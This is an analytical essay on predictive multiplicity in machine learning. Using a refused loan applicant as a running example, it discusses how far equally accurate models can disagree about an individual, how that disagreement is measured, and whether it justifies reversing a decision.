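A bank can arrive at a different model in many ways. The sample of past loans would be different if the bank had collected it a year earlier. The developer chooses the features, and may record time in current work in months or only as more or less than two years. The developer also sets the hyperparameters, settings fixed before training, such as how many tests a decision tree can apply in a row. The model can also depend on the random seed, a number that determines the software's random choices, including the starting weights of a neural network. *An Epistemic and Aleatoric Decomposition of Arbitrariness* (Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that adding or removing a single training case can change the prediction for somebody else, and even the way a computer rounds numbers can change the outcome of a borderline case.

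### Counting disagreement about one person

The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a 1950 film in which witnesses give believable but incompatible accounts of the same crime. Researchers therefore call the set of comparably good models the Rashomon set. Frohnapfel and colleagues define it relative to the most accurate model available, $g_0$:

$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, g \in \mathcal{H} : \mathrm{acc}(g) \geq \mathrm{acc}(g_0) - \varepsilon \,\}.$$

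Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the type of model, such as decision trees, and $\mathrm{acc}$ is accuracy on test cases. The tolerance, $\varepsilon$, is how much accuracy a model may lose and still count as comparably good.

Suppose the bank retrains its model 100 times and all 100 versions are accurate enough to count. Of these, 62 refuse the self-employed applicant and 38 approve her. With $n_1$ for the number that approve and $n_0$ for the number that refuse, her conflict ratio is

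$$c(x) = \frac{\min\{n_1(x),\, n_0(x)\}}{|\mathcal{R}|} = \frac{\min\{38,\, 62\}}{100} = 0.38.$$

A ratio of 0 means all the models agree, and 0.5 means they are evenly split. The bank can calculate the ratio for a new applicant because it depends only on the models' predictions, not on whether she would have repaid. Whether 0.38 is enough to reverse a refusal is a separate question.

An applicant should ask for both counts, because the ratio does not show which answer is in the minority. It would also be 0.38 if 62 models had approved her, and the bank's refusal would then be the less common result. She should also ask how many models there were, because 100 is a small sample. If the true approval rate is 38%, another 100 retrained models could easily include between 29 and 47 that approve her.

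Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, use a closely related measure called self-consistency, the probability that two models picked at random agree about a person. With $B$ models, of which $B_0$ refuse and $B_1$ approve, they estimate it as

$$SC(x) = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)} = 1 - \frac{2 \times 62 \times 38}{100 \times 99} \approx 0.52.$$

The score is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly, so two of the bank's models agree about this applicant barely more than half the time. Cooper and colleagues count every model that a training procedure produces, without first checking that it is accurate enough.

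For a whole dataset, Frohnapfel and colleagues propose δ-ambiguity, the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level $\delta$:

$$\mathcal{A}_\delta = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbf{1}[c(x) > \delta].$$

If 120 of a bank's 1,000 customers have ratios above 0.30, the 0.30-ambiguity is 12%. An auditor can use this figure to see how common the problem is, but not to tell whether a particular refusal is one of the disputed ones.

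### The earlier measurements

Marx and colleagues had defined ambiguity more simply, as the share of people who would get a different answer from at least one comparably good model. That is the same as setting $\delta$ to 0. They also defined discrepancy, the largest share of answers that could change if the developer switched to a single competing model. In the example with 100 borrowers, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%.

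They measured both on COMPAS, a much-studied set of records about defendants in the United States that researchers use to predict reoffending. One linear model within 1 percentage point of the best gave a different answer from the best model for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the answer depended on which of the models within that margin was used.

To find out whom the choice of model affected, Marx and colleagues took people one at a time and searched for the most accurate linear model that would reverse that person's prediction. A refused applicant could use such a result to show how much accuracy the bank would have to give up to approve her. The result means little for a very flexible model, though, because changing one person's prediction can leave everyone else's the same and so adds at most one mistake.

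Ambiguity also counts a person the same way whether 1 or 250 out of 500 models give a different prediction. Cooper and colleagues avoided this by measuring self-consistency for each person. They trained 101 random forests, each a collection of decision trees, on resampled COMPAS data. About half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which corresponds to a conflict ratio above roughly 0.18, and nearly a quarter had one close to 0.5. In the Adult data, an older set of US census records used to predict income, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9.

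Low self-consistency was a good warning of error. Cooper and colleagues combined the models' answers and withheld a prediction whenever self-consistency fell below 0.75. In the Adult data, the combined models would have been wrong about close to 40% of the people for whom they withheld a prediction, compared with 8% of the rest.

In experiments by Cooper and colleagues, models trained on different samples had very different error rates for the same groups, so an audit of a single model may find or miss a gap partly by chance. When the researchers combined many models, most of the gaps between groups nearly disappeared. For COMPAS, the false alarm rates for white and non-white people differed by between 1.8 and 3 percentage points.

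All of these measures use yes-or-no answers, so they don't show how much the scores differ between models. Khan and colleagues imagine three equally accurate credit models with a threshold of 0.50. One applicant gets scores of 0.20, 0.85 and 0.90, and another gets 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52. Both have a conflict ratio of one third, but the first applicant's scores range from very poor to very good, while the second's are almost identical and fall just on either side of the threshold.

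The self-employed applicant's scores appear to be fairly scattered, given her 38 approvals. If they follow a bell curve centred on 0.47, 38% of them will be above 0.50 when the standard deviation is about 0.10, but only about 7% will be when it is 0.02. An applicant whose scores centre on 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10 would get almost no approvals and have a conflict ratio near 0, even though those scores are just as scattered as hers. The 100 scores are therefore worth requesting from the bank as well as the counts.

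### Building the set of models

Nobody can list every neural network that would do a given job. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore recommend a shortcut that works for any type of model:

1. Choose the type of model and find the most accurate version, by repeatedly training on one part of the data and checking on the rest.
2. Train many more versions, each on a bootstrap sample. The software draws this sample at random from the training data with replacement, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. Vary the hyperparameters and the random seed at the same time.
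3. Check all the versions on the same test cases, and discard any that fall further below the best one than the tolerance allows.
4. Run the remaining versions on the person's file and count how many approve and how many refuse.

They tested the shortcut on synthetic data for which they knew the correct conflict ratios. The data formed three well-separated clusters. All the points in one outer cluster had the first label and all those in the other had the second, while the middle cluster, with half of all the points, was an even mixture. The correct ratio was therefore 0.5 in the middle cluster and 0 elsewhere. When 10,000 decision trees learned from the same 8,000 points, with only the settings and seeds varied, they gave similar answers even in the middle cluster, so the ratios came out much too low. Training each tree on 8,000 fresh points recovered the correct ratios. Bootstrap samples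 of 800 points did nearly as well, even with only 200 trees, and fell short mainly in finding the most evenly split cases.

The results were similar for real people. Frohnapfel and colleagues used US census survey data on about 1.7 million Californians to train decision trees that predicted whether someone had a job. They compared several ways of producing 253 trees from samples of up to 7,000 people. Training every tree on the same sample again revealed the least disagreement, and randomly leaving out one of the 13 features revealed little more. Bootstrapping was about as good at revealing disagreement as drawing fresh samples, and found even more people with conflict ratios above 0.4. A bank that retrains its model on the same data with new seeds will therefore probably understate how unstable its decisions are.

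For simple decision trees, an algorithm called TreeFarms can list every comparably good model, so Frohnapfel and colleagues could use it to check how much disagreement their shortcut misses. In the COMPAS data, TreeFarms found over two million such trees, which disagreed about 52.04% of people. The shortcut, which used only 500 retrained trees, found disagreement about 47.99% of people, or 92% as many.

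It measured the degree of disagreement less exactly. When $\delta$ was above 0, it overstated ambiguity in the COMPAS data and in records of student dropouts, and tended to understate ambiguity in a European social survey. Some difference is unavoidable because TreeFarms gives equal weight to every tree, including those that ordinary training would hardly ever produce. For a refused applicant, the retrained models are arguably the better comparison, because the bank might actually have used one of them.

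### How close in accuracy is close enough?

In their experiments on synthetic data and census data, Frohnapfel and colleagues set the tolerance for decision trees at 0.1, so a tree could be 10 percentage points less accurate than the best one and still count as equally good. Models that far apart are not equally good. The best census model was 77.6% accurate, while always predicting the more common answer would have been about 53.1% accurate. A tree that barely qualified, at 67.6%, had lost about two fifths of the best model's advantage over that simple rule. If a bank's best model made 50 mistakes per 1,000 borrowers, a tolerance of 0.1 would admit a model that made 150.

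Half the points in the invented data are coin tosses, so no model can be more than about 75% accurate in the long run. The best tree exceeded that limit by luck, scoring 78.2% on the 2,000 test points, because picking the highest of thousands of results favours lucky ones. Using its inflated score as the benchmark makes the set harder to enter than the tolerance suggests, but a tree could still qualify while getting about 14% of the easy points wrong.

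The wide tolerance does little to weaken the main finding about resampling, because Frohnapfel and colleagues kept it fixed while they compared methods. They also found the same pattern in neural networks and boosted trees with a tolerance of 0.02. The tolerance matters more for the COMPAS figures, where it was 0.05, applied to accuracy minus a penalty for complicated trees. The best tree there was only 11.6 percentage points more accurate than always giving the more common answer. The 52% is therefore not the share of people about whom equally good models disagree.

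In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) examine how much the tolerance matters. They consider every possible way of assigning yes or no to the people in a dataset, and keep the assignments whose expected accuracy is within the tolerance of the best possible model's. In a large dataset, nearly all of these are almost as inaccurate as the tolerance allows, because there are far more ways to be slightly worse than to be the best. With a tolerance of 0.02, a typical assignment in this set disagreed with the best model on about 12% of the people in the German Credit data.

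They also derive the share of the set that departs from the best model's answer about a particular person. If $p$ is the true probability of repaying, the best model's confidence is $w = |2p - 1|$, and in a large dataset the share is

$$q(w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{C w}},$$

where $C$ gets smaller as the tolerance grows. Because $q$ is always below 0.5, it is also the person's conflict ratio. The table applies the formula to two applicants, on the assumption that confidence varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the dataset, which is close to how the German Credit data behave.

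| Tolerance | Conflict ratio if the true chance of repaying is 0.47 | Conflict ratio if it is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.15 | below 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, a fifth of the models would lend to someone with only a 20% chance of repaying, and the bank could fairly answer that those models are worse. These figures are probably higher than retraining would give, because the set includes assignments that no training procedure would produce. But they show that a conflict ratio means little unless the bank also discloses the tolerance.

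*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that the right tolerance depends on the application. Marx and colleagues suggest making it just wide enough that the set probably includes the model that would do best in use. The developer can judge this from the confidence interval around the measured accuracy. If a bank measures 95% accuracy on 1,000 borrowers, chance alone makes that figure uncertain by about 1.4 percentage points either way, so a tolerance of 0.01, or one percentage point, would be easy to defend.

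Accuracy is also only one way to compare models. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, found that the amount of disagreement among near-best models varied considerably with the measure of performance, such as how well the models ranked people by risk or how closely their probabilities matched observed frequencies.

### How often it happens

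Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, used a statistical test instead of a fixed tolerance to decide which models were equally valid. They trained 1,500 neural networks on five kinds of medical image, 1,000 of them for the main experiments. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 50 versions that differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the last layer. A version passed the test if the confidence interval for its error rate overlapped with that of the best version. All but two of the 1,000 passed.

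The share of unstable cases ranged from 1.2% for one network design on blood cell images to 50% for another design on breast ultrasounds. A case counted as unstable if even one of the 50 versions gave a different answer, so the 50% overstates how often any two versions disagreed. Two randomly chosen versions of that ultrasound network agreed on about 89% of the images. Still, a doctor who used one version could not have known which patients' results depended on the seed.

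The overlap test is lenient when there are few test cases. With only 156 ultrasounds, a network with an error rate of just under 21.8% could pass as equal to one with 9.6%. With 8,825 abdominal scans, the permitted difference shrank to about one percentage point. A bank with a tiny validation set could therefore use this test to call almost any model comparable, when it has only failed to show that the model is worse. Lockfisch and colleagues also ran McNemar's test, which compares two models case by case and can detect smaller differences. On the abdominal test scans, it found only 12% of the other versions of one network design indistinguishable from the best. Even by this stricter test, other versions were indistinguishable from the best in every combination of dataset and design.

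More accurate models reduced the instability. With the ultrasounds, a network almost four times larger raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and the share of stable cases by 12.8 percentage points. With chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate, and the share of stable cases hardly changed.

Instability can also be fairly limited in a system that affects people's liberty. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They built 78 alternative scoring models within a tolerance of 0.01 and ran them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. Most of the remaining cases were close to the threshold.

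The models could have agreed less often. Singh and Castillo prove a lower limit on how often models with a given error rate must agree, and for models that are wrong about 35% of the time, as similar ones were, the limit is only about 54%. The 78 models gave quite different weights to the same features, but they agreed because they made many of the same mistakes. Singh and Castillo suggest that agreement may have been higher because they required that rehabilitation never raise a prisoner's score and that error rates be similar across groups. A bank would narrow its set of models in a comparable way if it rejected any in which missed payments improve an applicant's score.

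*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier research that found disagreement between models is greatest near the decision threshold and disproportionately affects minorities. In predictions of rearrest, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found an ambiguity of 98% for Hispanic people, compared with 49% for white people and 39% for African Americans. But disadvantaged groups are not always more affected. In the Adult data, Dai and colleagues found that predictions changed more often for men than for women because more men had probabilities near 0.5.

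Adjusting a model to treat groups equally can also concentrate the changed answers in one group. In the German Credit data, with a tolerance of 0.004, randomly chosen models changed the answers for 6.2% of women and 5.1% of men. The model that equalised approval rates changed them for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men.

### When every model agrees

If the tolerance is reasonable, a conflict ratio above 0 proves that comparably good models disagree about a person. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that a ratio of 0 proves much less, because retraining produces only some of the possible models. If 200 retrained models all refuse an applicant, up to about 1.5% of the models that the same procedure could produce might still approve her. The result also holds only for the type of model retrained, so a bank that retrains decision trees alone does not know what a neural network would have decided.

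Unanimous models can also be wrong. Lockfisch and colleagues found chest X-rays that all 50 versions of a network misread, so comparing the versions could not expose those errors. The same must have happened with the Catalan prisoners. If each of the 78 models was wrong about 35% of people and they disagreed about only 30%, all 78 were wrong about the same people in at least 5% of cases. Models trained on few people similar to the person being assessed may agree only because they extrapolate in the same way.

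Even if all 100 of the bank's models had refused the self-employed applicant, the decision could still have been wrong, because the models all learned from the same loan records and used the same features. Retraining cannot correct a mistake repeated throughout those records or take account of a signed two-year contract that the application form had no field for.

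## Whether disagreement between models justifies reversing a decision

Of the bank's 100 comparably good models, 62 refuse the self-employed applicant and 38 approve her. A split this wide is a good reason to review her case but a much weaker reason to reverse the refusal, because most of the models also result in refusal.

### The argument from arbitrariness

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, ask why anyone should have to accept a refusal from one model when an equally accurate model would have approved them. Applied to the loan, the argument runs as follows:

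1. The evidence supports all 100 models equally.
2. The models disagree about the applicant.
3. The bank has no good reason to prefer the model it used.
4. The bank therefore has no justification for refusing her rather than approving her.

Freiesleben and colleagues consider models equally supported only if the same selection process could have produced them and they meet the same standard of performance. Some of a developer's choices in that process reflect knowledge of lending, while others follow convention or, like the random seed, are arbitrary. A model that was as accurate as the bank's but ignored what lenders know about borrowers would not qualify. They also want the models drawn at random, without reference to the applicant's file. Otherwise an applicant could search for a model that approves her, and a bank could collect models that refuse her.

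The bank can most easily dispute the claim that it had no reason to prefer its model. It may have chosen one that is easier to explain or that treats groups more equally. In the United States, it may even have been legally required to choose the more equal model. Black and colleagues point out that, under the official commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders risk liability if they pass over an equally accurate model with smaller disparities between groups. A bank with such a reason has not chosen its model arbitrarily, but the reason has nothing to do with whether this applicant will repay, so it doesn't make the refusal any more likely to be correct.

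Black and colleagues also report an argument by the legal scholar Pauline Kim that nobody is entitled to have a developer choose one model over an equally accurate alternative. Kim was defending developers who pick the less discriminatory model, but the same argument weakens the applicant's case. If the applicant has no right to be judged by one of the 38 models that approve her, their existence does not entitle her to a loan, and she still needs a way to show that the disagreement makes her rejection an error.

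### From disagreement to a chance of error

Freiesleben and colleagues provide one in their Theorem 4. Suppose the applicant's file is accurate and the bank's model is a random draw from those its selection process could have produced. Then

$$\Pr_H\big(\hat{d}(x) \neq d(x)\big) \;\geq\; \min\big\{\Pr_H(\hat{d}(x) = 1),\ \Pr_H(\hat{d}(x) = 0)\big\}.$$

Here $H$ stands for the modelling choices, such as the settings and the seed, and the probabilities are over random draws of those choices. The left side is the chance that a model drawn this way makes the epistemically incorrect decision about her. The right side is her true conflict ratio, estimated from the 100 models as 0.38.

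The proof considers two cases. The correct decision, $d(x)$, is fixed, although nobody knows what it is.

- If the correct decision is to refuse her, every model that approves her is wrong, so the chance of error is 38%.
- If the correct decision is to approve her, every model that refuses her is wrong, so the chance of error is 62%.

One of these must be true, so the chance of error is at least 38%.

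A small set of models tends to understate the bound, especially when the true split is close to even. If exactly half of all possible models would approve someone, ten of them will often divide six to four or seven to three by chance. The smaller side averages about 38% of the models instead of 50%, and with 100 models it averages about 46%.

### Which answer is right?

The 38% describes how the bank arrives at a model, before it has picked one. Once the bank has refused the applicant, the refusal is either right or wrong, and the theorem doesn't show which. Lockfisch and colleagues likewise distinguish disagreement from error, since disagreement shows that an equally valid model could have made a different prediction, whether or not the original prediction is correct.

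If the bank's model had approved someone with the same split of 62 to 38, the theorem would give that approval the same minimum chance of error. If 38% were enough to reverse a refusal, it would also be enough to withdraw a loan. The bound can never exceed 50%, so the theorem alone cannot show that any decision is more likely to be wrong than right. Freiesleben and colleagues list disagreement among the kinds of evidence that can warrant a reversal, but their theorem establishes only a serious possibility of error. That meets the triggering standard for a review but not the overturn standard.

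The number of models on each side can help determine whether to reverse a decision, if we assume that equally well-supported models deserve equal trust. The chance that approval is correct then equals the share of models that approve. Under this assumption, the refusal of the self-employed applicant has a 38% chance of being wrong. If the bank had refused another applicant whom 62 of the 100 models would have approved, that refusal would have a 62% chance of being wrong. Both cases have a conflict ratio of 0.38, but on the balance of probabilities only the second refusal should be reversed.

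Equal trust in the models is a stronger assumption than any in Theorem 4, and it fails if the models share a mistake. Still, a bank would find the assumption awkward to reject. The bank relies on one of these models, and if it believes most of the others are wrong about someone, it should be able to explain why.

### Borderline cases, human judgement and other lenders

A bank might object that every threshold leaves some people close to it, and that it cannot reopen every close case. This describes the applicant's case fairly if her scores all fall near 0.50. If 0.47 is also her true probability of repaying and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, refusing people like her is barely more accurate than approving them. She then has little ground to complain about accuracy, but the bank would also lose little by reversing its decision. The objection fails when the scores are widely scattered,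 because the bank then cannot tell whether the applicant is a good risk or a terrible one.

Human decision-makers are inconsistent too, so replacing the model with a loan officer may replace one arbitrary answer with another. *(De)Noise* (2024) describes attempts to make people's decisions more consistent, and every treatment that significantly improved both accuracy and consistency relied on help from an algorithm. This is a good reason not to assume that a person will do better, but it does not justify the refusal. A bank can also measure how unstable a model is by running 100 versions on the same file and counting the answers. It can hardly do the same with a loan officer, who would remember the file.

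The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman raise a deeper objection in "The Algorithmic Leviathan". As Black and colleagues summarise it, arbitrariness matters only when one algorithm shuts a person out of opportunities across the board. An employer or lender with odd criteria does limited harm if the applicant can try elsewhere. A bank that picks its borrowers badly also loses money, and it is not obvious that applicants have a right to make it pursue profit more efficiently.

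Applicants can be less likely to be refused everywhere when banks use different models. Suppose the self-employed applicant tries five banks, each of which trains its own model and has an independent 62% chance of refusing her. All five will refuse her with probability $0.62^5$, or about 9%. If the banks all buy the same model, the probability is 62%. Real banks probably fall somewhere in between, since they often rely on similar data. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can also make the decision-makers' collective decisions worse, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone.

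Making decisions more consistent can therefore make exclusion worse. If all five banks replaced their separate models with the same majority vote, they would all refuse her. Gur-Arieh and Lee's *Consistently Arbitrary or Arbitrarily Consistent* (2025), cited in *Data as a Lever* (2025), is about this tension. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) allows that some arbitrariness in hiring may be acceptable or even necessary, because it keeps employers from all rejecting the same people.

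Uniform refusals can be justified. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) gives the example of people who try to become lawyers without passing the bar exam, whom every employer can reject with good reason. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a quick analogy with farming, where a single crop is vulnerable to a single disease, does not establish that shared algorithms are bad.

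Creel and Hellman's objection makes the applicant's complaint less urgent if other banks will consider her, but it gives the bank no reason to think that its refusal was correct. The objection is also weak when a public body makes the decision, because somebody who claims a state benefit usually has only one office to apply to, and one arbitrary model can exclude them completely. Black and colleagues disagree with Creel and Hellman more broadly, and cite legal scholars who want protection against arbitrary algorithms even where people have alternatives.

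### Ways to settle the disagreement

A bank that knows its models disagree still has to make a decision. The table shows how four possible remedies would affect the self-employed applicant.

| Remedy | Result for the applicant | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the models | Refusal | Keeps any mistake that most models share |
| Review by a person | Depends on the reviewer and the evidence | Costs time, and reviewers differ |
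| Random choice of a model | 38% chance of a loan | Gives no reason that concerns her |
| Most favourable model | Loan | Approves more people who will default |

Majority voting makes the fewest mistakes if all the models deserve equal trust. In her case, it has a 38% chance of being wrong, compared with about 47% for a randomly chosen model. But Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) warn in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* that combining models hides their disagreement and makes the system harder to challenge. A bank that uses majority voting should therefore record the vote count and disclose it. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that combining or reconciling equally good models may not produce the fairer decisions that supporters of these methods promise.

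A vote also ignores how far each score is from the threshold. Suppose 62 models put somebody's chance of repaying at 0.45 and the other 38 put it at 0.90. A majority vote would refuse the loan, but the average score is 0.62, well above the threshold. If the bank trusts the models equally, it should use the average, because that is its best estimate of the person's chance of repaying. For the self-employed applicant, voting and averaging give the same result if her scores centre on 0.47.

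The system can also withhold a decision and pass the case to a person. Meyer and colleagues point out that withholding a decision often means doing nothing, which for a loan applicant amounts to a refusal, so the bank has to provide a reviewer. If 12% of its applicants have conflict ratios above 0.30, a reviewer must read 120 files for every 1,000 applications. Meyer and colleagues suggest combining models first to reduce the disagreement, then sending only the remaining doubtful cases to people.

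Lotteries are an established way to share out scarce goods, such as public housing, among people with equally strong claims. Black and colleagues distinguish a random choice, which somebody deliberately leaves to chance, from an arbitrary one, which nobody has thought about. A bank that trains a single model with an unexamined random seed has in effect held a lottery without deciding to. An open lottery would be more honest, and it would give the applicant a new chance at each bank. But unlike public housing, a loan has a value to the bank that depends on whether the borrower repays, and a lottery ignores any evidence for approving or refusing it.

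Using the most favourable model's decision settles every disagreement in the applicant's favour, so the results depend heavily on how many models the bank trains. Suppose only 2% of the possible models would approve a certain person. The chance that at least one approves is 18% with ten models and 79% with 78. A bank that adopted this remedy would have to fix the number of models in advance, or its developers could change the lending policy just by training more.

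### Resolving doubt in the prisoner's favour

Singh and Castillo tested this kind of policy on the Catalan prison data. For each prisoner they took the lowest risk score that any of their 78 models produced, so a single favourable model was enough for a prediction that the person would not reoffend. They defend the policy with the legal principle of *favor rei*, which resolves doubt in favour of the defendant. They describe it as a built-in appeal, because prisoners get the result of a successful objection without having to find the evidence for one.

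They applied the policy to the 1,881 released prisoners from their comparison of models, 29% of whom reoffended. The table compares the policy's results with the average for ten single models of the same type.

| Measure | Single models | Lowest-risk policy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reoffenders wrongly rated as likely to reoffend (false positives) | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Reoffenders wrongly rated as unlikely to reoffend (false negatives) | 17.0% | 31.1% |
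| Overall accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 70.0% | 70.6% |

In this group, the policy spared about 200 people a false alarm but missed about 77 more people who went on to reoffend. Singh and Castillo acknowledge the harm to public safety, though the system Catalan prisons currently use missed 84.3% of reoffenders.

Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for reoffenders and non-reoffenders, hardly changed. The policy mainly replaced one kind of mistake with another, and overall accuracy rose because most people do not reoffend. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the policy's effect, because the 78 models, unlike the ten single models, came from a search for small differences between groups. But when Singh and Castillo compared remedies within the set of 78, the lowest-risk policy had higher balanced accuracy than combining the models or choosing one at random.

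The data may have favoured leniency. About 55% of the people in the training data had reoffended, because it takes five years to confirm that somebody has not, and the researchers had to leave out the more recent non-reoffenders. Models trained on such data are likely to overestimate risk for a group in which only 29% reoffend, and taking the lowest score partly corrects for this. On the training data, this policy was less accurate than the single models (72.3% compared with 76.0%). Singh and Castillo reply that any real system would face the same delay in confirming outcomes.

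A bank could therefore expect a similar gain only if its models overestimated the risk of default. If the estimates were about right, using the most favourable model would mostly add bad loans. The moral argument is also weaker in lending. Singh and Castillo propose the policy for punitive decisions, where the individual suffers if the system overestimates the risk. Refusing a loan can do serious harm, but it is not a punishment, and a borrower who gets a loan she cannot repay may be worse off than if the bank had refused her.

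### When people make the final decision

Disagreement between models matters less if it doesn't affect people's decisions. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether it does in a field experiment at a highly selective American university. Admissions officers read 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10 for how likely the applicant was to be admitted, based on past decisions. The scores came from two models of similar accuracy, one trained on a single year of applications and the other on two years. For each application, officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

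The two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants (73.2%). The university admitted about 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown and about 4.4% of those whose higher score was shown. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant, and it did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the results rule out an effect larger than roughly one percentage point. But so few places are available that a one-point effect would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter. The experiment is good evidence that the officers did not simply follow the score, but it does not rule out an effect that many applicants would care about.

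It also cannot show why the effect was so small. The officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have used them but discounted modest differences. They were experienced and also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university never used the score as a cut-off. Lee and colleagues caution that people with less expertise or less freedom to disagree might respond differently.

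Someone who challenges such a decision has to show both that the score affected the result and that another model would have given a better one. The self-employed applicant can show the first, because her bank's software refused her as soon as her score fell below the threshold.

### Which remedies people accept

Meyer and colleagues asked 358 American adults how an organisation should decide when two equally good models disagree. Each person considered one of eight situations, including a tax audit, a medical scan and an airline upgrade, and chose repeatedly between pairs of remedies. They picked a human expert 79.5% of the time when that was an option, and a random choice 27.9% of the time. The usual practice of using the original model and ignoring the disagreement was also unpopular.

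People preferred a human expert more strongly when the stakes were high. They were also more willing to grant the favourable outcome by default for rewards than for punishments. Singh and Castillo propose nearly the opposite, granting the favourable outcome by default only in punitive decisions. However, none of the situations involved a loan or a prison sentence, and the people answering had nothing at stake.

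In a survey by Meyer and colleagues, learning that equally good models can disagree did not make participants rate the systems as less fair overall. Participants became slightly more doubtful about the outcomes and slightly more comfortable with using the system at all. They were not told that the models disagreed about them personally, and the researchers expect that telling them would lower the ratings. The survey measures what people find acceptable, which is relevant to designing an appeal process but doesn't show which remedy produces the most correct decisions.

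The popularity of human review also depends on what people imagine the reviewer will do. A loan officer who sees only the features and the score has no more information than the 100 models had, and may only add one more vote. If the officer can ask the self-employed applicant about her two-year contract and the client who has just left, the review can draw on evidence that none of the models had.

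## Uncertainty in a prediction about one person

Two people can get the same score from very different amounts of evidence. Suppose the bank refuses both the self-employed applicant and a warehouse worker with a steady salary, who each score 0.47. The bank has lent to only 17 people much like the self-employed applicant, 8 of whom (47%) repaid, but to 4,000 people much like the warehouse worker, 1,880 of whom (also 47%) repaid.

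If the earlier borrowers were a random sample of people like each applicant, the 95% confidence interval for the repayment rate runs from about 0.45 to 0.49 for him and from about 0.26 to 0.69 for her. His interval is entirely below the 0.50 threshold, while hers extends well to both sides of it. If the bank initially considered every repayment rate equally likely, it should now estimate a 41% chance that people like her repay often enough to pass, and a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 that people like him do.

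### Two kinds of uncertainty

More records would hardly help the bank predict whether the warehouse worker will repay. The bank already knows that slightly fewer than half of such borrowers repay, and nothing in his file shows whether he will be one of them. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains no matter how much data the bank collects on the same features. The self-employed applicant's case also involves epistemic uncertainty, which more data, better features or a better model could reduce.

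A standard formula separates the two. Write $p$ for the unknown repayment rate of people like the applicant, and $\bar{p}$ for the average of its plausible values. Then

$$\underbrace{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The total uncertainty is about 0.249 for both applicants. The epistemic part is about 0.015 for her, or 6% of the total, and 0.00006 for him. If the bank disclosed only the total, the two cases would look the same, even though the epistemic part determines how likely each refusal is to break the bank's own rule.

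The border between the two kinds of uncertainty shifts when the features change. In the earlier example of the two-year contract, 47% of applicants would repay, but the rate was 75% among those with a long contract and 28% among the rest. Adding a question about the contract to the form removed much of the uncertainty, which no number of extra records on the old features could have done.

Extra features also leave a model with fewer similar cases to learn from. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) describes a medical model that predicts a patient's outcome from the most similar earlier patients. If its developer adds each patient's height and weight at every year of life, the additional relevant information reduces epistemic uncertainty, but the model has far fewer similar patients to learn from, which increases it.

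The bank can gauge the epistemic part of the uncertainty by checking how much its retrained models disagree. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi, 2021) proposes this method. If the models share a mistake, their disagreement will understate the epistemic uncertainty.

### Does one person have a probability?

The intervals above assume that the bank knows which borrowers are "much like" an applicant. Suppose the self-employed applicant belongs to three groups with different repayment rates: 58% for borrowers with her income, 52% for renters her age, and 47% for the recently self-employed. The bank would give her the loan if it judged her by her income but not if it judged her by her work history.

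Philosophers call such a group a reference class, and they call the difficulty of choosing one the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Hans Reichenbach, who wrote in 1949 that a person belongs to many classes "from which different probabilities will result". Narrowing the class until everyone in it matches the applicant exactly does not help, because she would then be its only member.

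*A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, warns that statistical evidence in court can be manipulated if there is no reason to choose one category over another. It seeks a solution in the methods statisticians use to choose between models.

The true repayment rate, $p(x)$, is defined only once the bank has chosen a list of features, and a different list would give a different rate. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* argues that this is not a real problem, because people construct probabilities with models rather than discover them. That may settle what a probability is, but the bank must still choose a number, and the applicant can still ask why it chose that one.

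Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use an example about rain to show that data can reveal little about a single case. In one possible world, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In another, rain is certain on half the days, chosen at random in advance, and impossible on the rest. The records of rain would look the same in both worlds. Likewise, a bank that sees half its borrowers repay cannot tell whether each had an even chance of repaying or whether half were always going to default.

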